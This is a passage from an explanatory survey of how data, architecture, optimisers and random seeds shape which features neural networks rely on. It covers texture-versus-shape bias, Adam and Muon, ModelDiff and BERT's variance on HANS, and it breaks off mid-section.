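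LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof about the XOR problem, in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, does not assume a constant kernel, so it allows the network to change what its units respond to. Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for the true rule both grow by a roughly constant percentage per step. Both also get an extra push, which is larger for the shortcut because a single input correlates with the label, while neither of the rule's two inputs does so alone. Ignoring slowly changing factors, the shortcut's push is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs, so it is about ten times as large with 100 inputs.

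The theorem covers ReLU networks that start with small weights and train on large batches of examples that are never repeated. It also requires exceptions to the shortcut to be vanishingly rare, but this matters only in the later part of the proof. If a fixed share of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut's weights stop growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut roughly matches how often the shortcut is right. The exceptions can then push the network towards the rule.

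LaBonte and Muthukumar worked out how long this takes for a simplified network with one unit. If λ is the share of exceptions, the rule's weight initially grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. The network therefore learns the rule more slowly when exceptions are rarer, but it may still learn it. In simulations of larger networks with enough exceptions, some units learned the rule while others kept the shortcut.

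The number of training examples can also change which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares a network to an idealised learner that looks for the shortest description of the labels. The description includes the bits needed to specify how to use a feature and the bits needed to correct that feature's errors. A simple shortcut takes fewer bits to specify, but the bits needed to correct its errors increase with the number of examples.

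As a made-up example, suppose the core feature makes no errors but takes 10,000 more bits to specify than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per example, so the core feature needs fewer bits in total after about 21,000 examples. If the shortcut is wrong 20% of the time, the switch comes after about 14,000. In experiments with real networks trained on images with artificial colours and watermarks, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

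### A ranking of text features

For a language model, the availability of a feature depends partly on *pretraining*, the model's initial training on a large amount of text. Researchers can estimate availability with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to test whether they encode the feature. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict a feature's influence on a model after *fine-tuning* (further training on a particular task) from how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this finding.

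In August 2026, a researcher tested whether a single score per feature could predict which feature a text classifier would use. If every training example with one label is Spanish computer code and every example with the other is English prose, a classifier can get them all right by detecting either the language or the code. Its outputs for Spanish prose and English code then show which feature it relies on.

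The researcher used 37 features, including language, capital letters, emotional tone and lying, and could build suitable passages for 663 pairs of them. Each pair can go together in two ways (Spanish with code or Spanish with prose, for example), which gives 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they had the intended features. All the main classifiers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Some were fine-tuned versions of the whole model, and others were probes that left its weights unchanged.

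The result of a contest is a margin: how strongly the classifier favours one feature over the other, in log-odds, on passages where the two disagree. A log-odds of 5, for instance, means odds of about 148 to 1. The researcher fitted a strength score s to each feature so that

margin ≈ s_A − s_B,

which is how chess ratings predict the result of a game between two players. To test the scores, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the scores to the others and predicted the result for the missing pair. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The predictions of the margins were less exact, with an R² of 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes.

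The strongest features included language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout a passage. Lying, harmful advice, references to being an AI and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. All four were stronger in fine-tuned classifiers based on a model with 27 billion weights than in those based on one with 1.7 billion, but only harmful advice was much stronger. So if the lies used to train a lie detector also differ from the true statements in tone or format, the classifier may well detect the tone or format instead.

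For probes, the strength of a feature is close to a measure of availability inside the model. Let u_A be half the average change in the activations when feature A switches from one value to the other, and let u_B be the same for feature B. A probe trained on passages in which A and B always go together responds roughly to the direction u_A + u_B. For a passage in which B has switched and A has not, its score is

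(u_A + u_B) · (u_A − u_B) = |u_A|² − |u_B|².

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more. This explains fine-tuned classifiers less well. They relied on some features, such as a random string inserted once into a passage, far more than expected from the size of the change in the activations.

When the prompt named the feature to classify by, fine-tuned classifiers usually followed that feature more closely, although they followed some of the strongest features less closely. Probes barely changed. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports a related effect without fine-tuning. When the examples in the prompt fitted more than one feature, simple explanations could steer which one a language model used.

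A single score per feature cannot explain every result. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad passages had the other, the fine-tuned classifier learned mood. When the researcher paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence, although under a fixed ranking it would have learned mood both times. Such reversals were uncommon and happened almost only with fine-tuning, and the researcher could not find out what determined them. Results were also unstable when two features were closely matched, and some fine-tuned classifiers used neither feature.

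The researcher thinks at least one of the study's conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80%. AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The greatest concern is that the AI-written passages, which the researcher only spot-checked, might differ in features nobody measured as well as the intended one. The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so it is unlikely to be specific to Qwen3-1.7B. But those checks used the same kind of generated passages, so they don't rule out a problem with the data.

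### When a stronger correlation helps a network learn the rule

Most of these results suggest that strengthening a shortcut's correlation with the label will make a model rely on it more. But Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a stronger correlation made some small networks more likely to learn the true rule.

They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. In one task, the label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Another task had the same label, but the shortcut was whether the first number was odd or even. In two other tasks, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder after dividing a single number by 3, using the first number in one task and the largest in the other.

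The researchers varied how often the shortcut matched the label in training. They counted a run as successful if, at any check during training, the network correctly classified all 2,048 lists in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. The one-layer networks have one attention head (a component that selects which numbers to read), and the two-layer networks have two per layer.

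| Label | Shortcut | Shortcut matches label | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even sum | Largest number | 50% (chance) | 33% | 0% |
| | | 70% | 7% | 43% |
| | | 90% | 0% | 77% |
| Odd or even sum | First number | 50% (chance) | 3% | 0% |
| | | 70% | 23% | 67% |
| | | 90% | 7% | 77% |
| Remainder of sum | First number | 15% | 23% | 93% |
| | | 33% (chance) | 37% | 0% |
| | | 50% | 37% | 90% |
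| Remainder of sum | Largest number | 15% | 27% | 27% |
| | | 33% (chance) | 7% | 3% |
| | | 50% | 50% | 17% |

In every task, the two-layer networks did worst when the shortcut matched the label only as often as chance. In the remainder tasks, they did better both when it matched more often and when it matched less often.

In Chou and Hoang's explanation, the network first learns the shortcut. If the shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of examples, the loss on those examples falls almost to zero, so they contribute little to the gradients that determine further updates. The exceptions still have a high loss and begin to dominate the updates. There are nine matching examples for every exception, and by the end of training the exceptions' gradients were about nine times as large as those of the matching examples in the one-layer networks and 17 times as large in the two-layer ones. A two-layer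 network may have room to build the true rule alongside the shortcut, while a one-layer network stays with the shortcut.

The same slowdown suppresses the rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, but here the exceptions remain 10% of the data and continue to drive changes in the network. Chou and Hoang support the explanation with measurements taken during training, but they did not alter the gradients directly to see whether the outcome would change.

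Some networks that failed in the table had not relied on the shortcut. When the largest number matched the label only by chance, the two-layer networks gave it just 8% of their attention on average at the end of training, and they had learned neither the shortcut nor the rule. When it matched the label 90% of the time, the successful two-layer networks gave it 22% and the unsuccessful ones 62%. The stronger correlation therefore made networks more likely to learn the rule, but also more likely to get stuck on the shortcut.

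With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks learned the odd-or-even rule at a 90% match, but 15 of them later fell back to nearly the shortcut's accuracy. The benefit of imbalance also depends on how hard the rule is to learn. When Chou and Hoang used numbers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, the two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in all ten runs at every setting, including the one where the shortcut was useless.

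## How architecture and training method change the choice

In Chou and Hoang's experiments, one-layer and two-layer networks trained on the same lists of numbers often learned different things. The data therefore only partly determine what a network learns. The network's *architecture* also matters, which means its layers, the connections between them and the calculation each unit performs. So does the *training recipe*, which covers everything else the engineer decides, such as how to alter the images before each training step, which weights to start from and which algorithm updates them.

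Depth and ReLU units can increase shortcut bias in synthetic data (see the previous section). In photographs, researchers have traced larger differences to the training method than to the architecture. Much of the evidence comes from a long dispute about whether classifiers rely on texture or shape.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The claim that networks trained on ImageNet classify by texture, while people classify by shape, rests mainly on an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). A convolutional neural network (CNN) scans an image with small filters and combines their responses layer by layer. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Four CNNs and a group of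 people then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so a network that answered "elephant" could recognise an ordinary picture of the cat.

The result is a percentage called the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

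To test whether the architecture caused the reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues kept ResNet-50 and changed its training images. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes largely intact but made the texture useless for predicting the label. A network trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. ResNet-50 can therefore classify by shape, but texture is often enough to classify ordinary photographs. Modified networks that could only use patches 9 pixels wide had the right category among their top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images. When the researchers trained and tested these networks on the redrawn images, the figure was only 10%.

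Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for a CNN to learn. They drew large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that shape and texture differed only in scale. AlexNet (an older CNN) and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

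Hermann and colleagues then studied *augmentation*, which means randomly altering training images. A common method cuts out a random part of each image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat photograph may show plenty of fur but no outline, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label. When they cropped from the centre of the image instead, shape bias rose by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points across the four architectures they tested.

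Other alterations make texture less reliable. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as the researchers added successive changes. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, and only the training recipe differed.

| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
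| Random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Each alteration applied to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Over the whole table, the network went from classifying 11.7% of images by shape to 38.3%, and from classifying 48.4% by texture to 23.3%. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 points on ordinary photographs, where texture is often good evidence. For instance, many ImageNet categories are dog breeds, and some breeds differ more in their coats than in their outlines.

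Architecture had a smaller effect. With standard random crops, the shape bias ranged from 11.2% for VGG16 to 28.2% for AlexNet, a spread of 17 points. This is larger than the effect of changing the crops alone, but much smaller than the 43 points between the first and last rows of the table. Hermann and colleagues also tried several training tasks that don't use labels, such as guessing how far an image has been rotated. Some lowered the texture bias and others raised it, but without the special augmentation, every combination of task and architecture still classified mostly by texture.

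### Is it really texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They make three criticisms of the conflicting images and the way people responded to them:

- **The "texture" contains other features.** It also carries colour and pieces of shape. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies of the object, such as a crowd of bottles, so the "bottle texture" included the outlines of bottles.
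- **The texture covers the whole image.** Style transfer put it on the background as well as on the object. A CNN adds up local evidence from all over the image, so it received more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
- **The answer buttons showed shapes.** Participants clicked on icons of the 16 categories, which were silhouettes. Someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" may have looked for the icon that matched the outline.

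They also object to measuring reliance by putting two cues in conflict, because the cue the classifier follows may just be the more conspicuous one. They instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the outline of the whole object, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey.

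Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. This time the answer buttons were labeled with words. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Whole outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
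| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images had less texture, but only 28% when the parts of objects were broken into pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that the earlier experiment may have made this look like a reliance on texture.

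The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable because the edits differ in strength. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet, which could cause errors unrelated to the missing shape. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the networks' scores could differ on harder images.

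A network can also pass the new test and fail the old one. Suppose a network gives a category 2 points for a matching texture and 1 point for a matching shape, and picks the category with the most points. If the texture is removed from a photograph of a cat, "cat" still wins by 1 point to 0, so accuracy does not fall. But for a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by 2 points to 1. Weakening a feature tests whether the network can classify correctly without it, whereas a conflict tests which feature has more influence when both are present. By the definition of reliance used so far (how much the output changes when one feature changes), this network relies on texture, even though it remains accurate when texture is removed.

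The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the edge of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that depends heavily on small-scale patterns. The newer experiment gives good reason to doubt that texture in the narrow sense, such as fur and skin, explains the original scores, but its title is too strong because the edits it compares were unequal.

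The two sides agree on the role of training. A modern recipe with stronger augmentation and longer training raised ResNet-50's score on shuffled parts from 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. The training data also matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same basic recipe on images from three fields. The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape, while those for medical images depended more on colour and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

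### Transformers and convolutional networks

A *vision transformer* divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from any of them, whereas a CNN's filters combine neighbouring pixels first. One might therefore expect transformers to rely more on whole objects and less on shortcuts, and Ghosal and Li reported in 2024 that vision transformers were more robust to spurious correlations than CNNs.

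*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) argues that this comparison was unfair. The transformers had gone through an elaborate pre-training recipe, which included blending pairs of images and softening their labels, but BiT, the CNN they were compared with, had not. The transformers' advantage could therefore have come from the recipe.

Zhang and colleagues compared four CNNs and four transformers of similar size, with 20 to 30 million weights each, all pre-trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned each network on Waterbirds, searching the same range of settings, and averaged the results over 16 runs. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. A network that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land, even if its average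 accuracy is high.

| CNN | Worst-group accuracy | Transformer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | Hiera-T | 43.6% |
| BiT-S | 42.4% | ViT-S | 43.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7% | DeiT3-S | 51.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 51.9% | Swin-T | 52.1% |

The best CNN and the best transformer perform almost equally well. The differences within each family are far larger, at 17.5 points among the CNNs and 8.5 among the transformers. Results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, were consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues also found settings for a DeiT transformer that scored 4.7 points higher than Ghosal and Li had reported for it, which suggests that the earlier study had not fully tuned its models.

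The comparison equalised model size, the photographs used for pre-training and the search for fine-tuning settings, but not the pre-training recipes, so a gap between two rows may still come from either architecture or recipe. According to Zhang and colleagues, ViT-S and DeiT3-S have exactly the same architecture and differ in their pre-training recipe. The 7.8-point gap between them therefore comes from the recipe. The 17.5-point gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2-T could come from the newer network's design, its newer recipe or both.

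Burgert and colleagues' scores support the same conclusion. ViT and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe had similar scores, 64% and 62% when the parts of objects were disrupted. The CLIP transformer, which has the same general kind of architecture as ViT but was trained on images paired with captions, matched people most closely.

Some of the remaining differences probably come from architecture. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when the parts were disrupted, and MobileNetV3 kept 22%, although both came from a public library of pre-trained models and were not trained with the basic recipe. MobileNetV3 is also much smaller than the others, so limited capacity may explain its result. Burgert and colleagues say that nobody has yet systematically separated the effects of architecture and training. Doing so would require training every architecture with every recipe.

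### Why Adam can learn more features than SGD

The *optimiser*, the algorithm that updates the weights, can also change which feature a network uses. The basic optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of examples. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been.

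If one weight has a gradient of 1 and another 0.01, SGD moves the first 100 times as far as the second. Adam's first step moves both by the same amount because it divides each gradient by its own size, leaving only the sign. A feature that produces small gradients can therefore grow under Adam while SGD is still mainly learning a stronger one.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, worked out the consequences for a two-layer ReLU network. In their data, examples with one label form a single cluster on the left, and examples with the other label form two clusters on the right, one above the other. Horizontal position alone separates the labels fairly well. Vertical position adds some information, because points far above or below the middle probably belong to the right-hand label. The best boundary is therefore bent.

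Under gradient descent, every unit in the network provably turns towards the horizontal direction, so the boundary ends up as a straight vertical line. With a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, some units point diagonally up and to the right and others diagonally down and to the right, so the boundary bends and the network uses both features. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simpler loss function than engineers normally use. In a simulation with 5,000 examples and an ordinary loss, the boundaries looked much like those in the proof, but Adam's accuracy was only 0.32 points higher than gradient descent's.

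The difference was much larger when the researchers added a shortcut. They trained a two-layer network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos, and put a small patch in the corner of every image, red for zeros and green for the rest. When they swapped the colours for the test, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the images correctly, and the one trained with Adam 86%. The digits and architecture were the same, so the gap reflects how much each optimiser led the network to rely on the patch. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for Adam, so it had learned something closer to a weighted sum of the pixels.

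Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar gap with images that had a handwritten zero or one in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. On the worst combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks relied overwhelmingly on the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, which shows that even the SGD network had encoded a good deal about the vehicles that its original last layer hardly used.

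Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Vasudeva and colleagues do not conclude that Adam is always better, since a preference for simple features can help on data that resemble the training set.

### Muon and the brightness of a pixel

A newer optimiser, Muon, goes further than Adam in evening out the updates. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices that connect one layer to the next. The update that gradient descent would make to such a matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs:

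G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns. Muon sets them all to approximately 1, so a weak pattern gets as large an update as a strong one.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare the two methods in a two-layer linear network that starts with very small weights. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and the time it needs for a pattern of strength s is proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at once. At time t, it has learned a pattern up to a strength of

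min(t², s).

If one pattern has strength 4 and another has strength 1, both reach 1 at time 1. The weaker pattern is then fully learned, and the stronger one keeps growing until time 2. Under gradient descent, the weaker pattern would take about four times as long to learn as the stronger one, and the network would use only the stronger one for much of that time.

Whether this protects a network from shortcuts depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small CNNs on handwritten digits and added to each image one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. At test time, they could leave out the pixel or move it to another digit's position. At the pixel's default brightness, when the pixel and the handwriting indicated different digits, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the handwriting, and the network trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel.

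The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness and recorded the best accuracy that each network reached during training on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. A faint pixel is a weak feature, so SGD spends a long time learning the digit before it learns the pixel, while Muon learns both from the start. A bright pixel is a strong feature, so SGD learns it first, while Muon learns the two more evenly and is more likely to learn the digit. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, though the researchers then had to measure it on images where the pixel and digit disagreed.

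This helps explain the earlier result with coloured patches. If the patch was the stronger feature for that network, SGD would learn it first and Adam would have the advantage. With a faint pixel, Adam also did worse than SGD.

The networks contained both features, but the optimiser changed how strongly each one affected the output. Dragutinović and colleagues trained probes on the last hidden layer, and the probes could identify both the digit and the pixel throughout training with either optimiser.

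*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* by Zhang and Liu (2026) gives further evidence against ranking optimisers by their resistance to shortcuts. In one task, the label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a single strong shortcut matched the label about 90% of the time in training. Reversing the shortcut changed 74% of the predictions of networks trained with Muon, more than with Adam (58%) or SGD. In another task, the label depended on how two signals combined, and the shortcut matched it about 65% of the time. Reversing the shortcut changed 7% of predictions with Muon, 9% with SGD and 10% with Adam. Networks trained with Muon therefore relied on the shortcut most in the first task and least in the second, but the tasks differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

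Even within one task, an optimiser's advantage can depend on inputs unrelated to the label. On the rarest type of example in the second task, Muon scored 67.6% and SGD 55.6%. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training but froze the weights attached to irrelevant background inputs at their initial random values, so the networks still received those inputs but could not adapt to them. Muon's lead disappeared, as its score rose to 84.4% and SGD's to 84.9%.

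All these experiments with Muon used small networks and artificial shortcuts. They explain how an optimiser can change a model's reliance on a feature, but they give little indication of how large the effect is in a modern language model.

### Finding differences that nobody thought to test

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided in advance which features to compare. A change in how a model is trained might also affect its reliance on features they hadn't considered. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding such features. The method compares two ways of training on the same dataset by identifying which training examples each one uses.

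The method builds on *datamodels*, which estimate how a model's output on one test image depends on the contents of the training set. Researchers train many networks, each on a different random subset S′ of the training images, and record how confidently each network gives the test image x its correct label. They then fit a linear formula,

f(x, S′) ≈ θₓ · 1(S′),

where 1(S′) is a list with a 1 for every training image in the subset and a 0 for every image left out. The list θₓ contains one weight per training image. A large positive weight means that including this image in the training set makes the network more confident about x. ModelDiff then proceeds as follows.

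1. **Compute datamodels for both training methods.** Each test image now has two lists of weights, θ¹ and θ², which the researchers scale to length 1. The lists are directly comparable because each position refers to the same training image.
2. **Remove what the two methods share.** The *residual* is the part of θ¹ that does not point in the direction of θ², or θ¹ − (θ¹ · θ²)θ².
3. **Look for a common direction.** A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the residuals of all the test images vary most. Each direction is a weighted set of training images that matters to one method and much less to the other. The test images whose residuals lie closest to it form a *subpopulation*.
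4. **Guess the feature and test it.** A person looks at the subpopulation, guesses what its images have in common and adds that feature to other test images. If the guess is right, the edit changes the outputs of networks trained with one method much more than those trained with the other.

As an example of the second step, suppose there are only two training images, one of a spider on bark and one of a spider on a web. For some test image, the weights are (0.8, 0.6) under the first method and (1, 0) under the second. The dot product of the two lists is 0.8, so the residual is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), which leaves weight only on the spider on the web.

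The fourth step is necessary because the first three only narrow down the possibilities. Images of spiders on webs may also share a blurred background or a certain kind of light, and a person could easily pick the wrong feature as the cause. Adding a web to unrelated images tests whether the web itself changes the classifier's output.

Shah and colleagues first compared ResNet-18 networks trained with and without standard augmentation (random crops and mirror images) on photographs of 17 kinds of animal. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%. It also made a subpopulation of spiders on webs stand out. When the researchers laid a faint web over random images, confidence in "spider" rose by 11 to 15 percentage points in the networks trained with augmentation (the paper's figures differ) and by about 1 point in those trained without it. Yellow polka dots raised confidence in "salamander"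 by 14 points with augmentation and 2 without.

The more accurate recipe therefore relied more on a background feature and on a texture. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that random crops increased texture bias, while the colour distortion, blur and noise they tested reduced it. Different augmentations can have opposite effects, so whether one helps depends on which features it disturbs.

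The second comparison was between ResNet-50 networks that started from ImageNet weights and ones that started from random weights. On Waterbirds, the pre-trained networks reached an average accuracy of 89.1%, and the others reached 63.9%. Many yellow birds in the data are landbirds, and adding a small yellow square to an image made the networks without pre-training up to 12 points more confident in "landbird" but made the pre-trained ones slightly less confident. Some landbird photographs have people in the background, and adding a face raised the pre-trained networks' confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 points but had no significant effect on the others. Pre-training had weakened the shortcut based on yellow and introduced one based on faces, which comparing accuracy alone would not reveal.

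For the third comparison, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with two versions of SGD. One used a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, and the other used a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024. A lower learning rate and larger batches both make training less noisy. Adding a pattern of two rectangles, roughly like the front of a truck, raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points in the less noisy version and 2 points in the noisier one. A black-and-white patch raised confidence in "dog" by 14 and 9 points, respectively. Because both settings changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

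Within each comparison, the architecture and training set were the same, so the differences come from the training method. They are averaged over many trained networks, so the quirks of a single run are not mistaken for an effect of the method. Shah and colleagues found similar directions when they used only test images on which the two training methods gave the same prediction, so the comparison can detect a difference in what the networks rely on before it causes a difference in accuracy.

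The method's main drawback is the number of networks it has to train, although a tenth as many gave similar results. Its edits, such as a web spread across an entire photograph or a yellow square pasted onto a landscape, are also crude and look like nothing in the training data. They show that one recipe makes networks more sensitive to such patterns than another, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a natural photograph of a web.

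## How chance in training changes the choice

Networks can rely on different features even if their data, architecture and training recipe are the same. In Chou and Hoang's odd-or-even task, 23 of 30 two-layer networks learned the true rule when the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time, but the other seven did not. Repeated runs usually differ only in their *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

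The initial weights can affect how much a trained model relies on each feature. For example, a made-up model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example the features x₁ and x₂ both equal the label. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. Because the features are identical, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 finish at 0.7 and 0.3, and weights that start at −0.1 and 0.3 finish at 0.3 and 0.7. The two trained models agree whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal, but if x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, the first outputs 1.4 and the second 0.6.

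The order of the examples makes no difference to this model. In a network with several layers, each update depends on what the units already respond to, so early examples can also affect which rule the network learns.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset that, like SNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

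The researchers then used HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

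Someone who had trained BERT only once might have concluded that it ignores word order, or that it often takes word order into account. Either conclusion could be wrong for models from other runs. Other mistakes appeared in every run. No model scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". Repeating the training distinguishes findings about the training procedure from findings about a single run.

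D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new examples from the training domain. They distinguish this from a structural failure, such as the cows and camels example, where the best predictor on the training distribution uses the background. An underspecified procedure may return a model that relies on the core feature, but you can't tell from a high test score whether it has.

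Researchers found the problem in several fields, including medical imaging. Fifty ResNet-50 networks scored 75.9% on ImageNet, give or take 0.11 points, but their scores varied far more on corrupted images. Among BERT models, a measure of reliance on gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports that networks with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different input features. That comparison used attribution methods, which can misidentify the features a model relies on.

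McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to the model, so small accidents determine which one it reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this by blending the weights of pairs of McCoy's models:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin of the loss. They found two basins. Models in the larger one were sensitive to sentence structure, and those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Blends of models from different basins had a higher loss.

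More training might not have moved a model to the other basin. In a related task, recognising paraphrases, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger basin with further training, but those well inside the smaller basin became more firmly separated from the larger one. The two groups of MNLI models also differed somewhat in their accuracy on ordinary examples, so one minimum may have been slightly better than the other.

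### Brackets that fit two rules

For Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the ambiguity was deliberate. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false, using data that fit two rules:

- **Counting:** a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** a string is true if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

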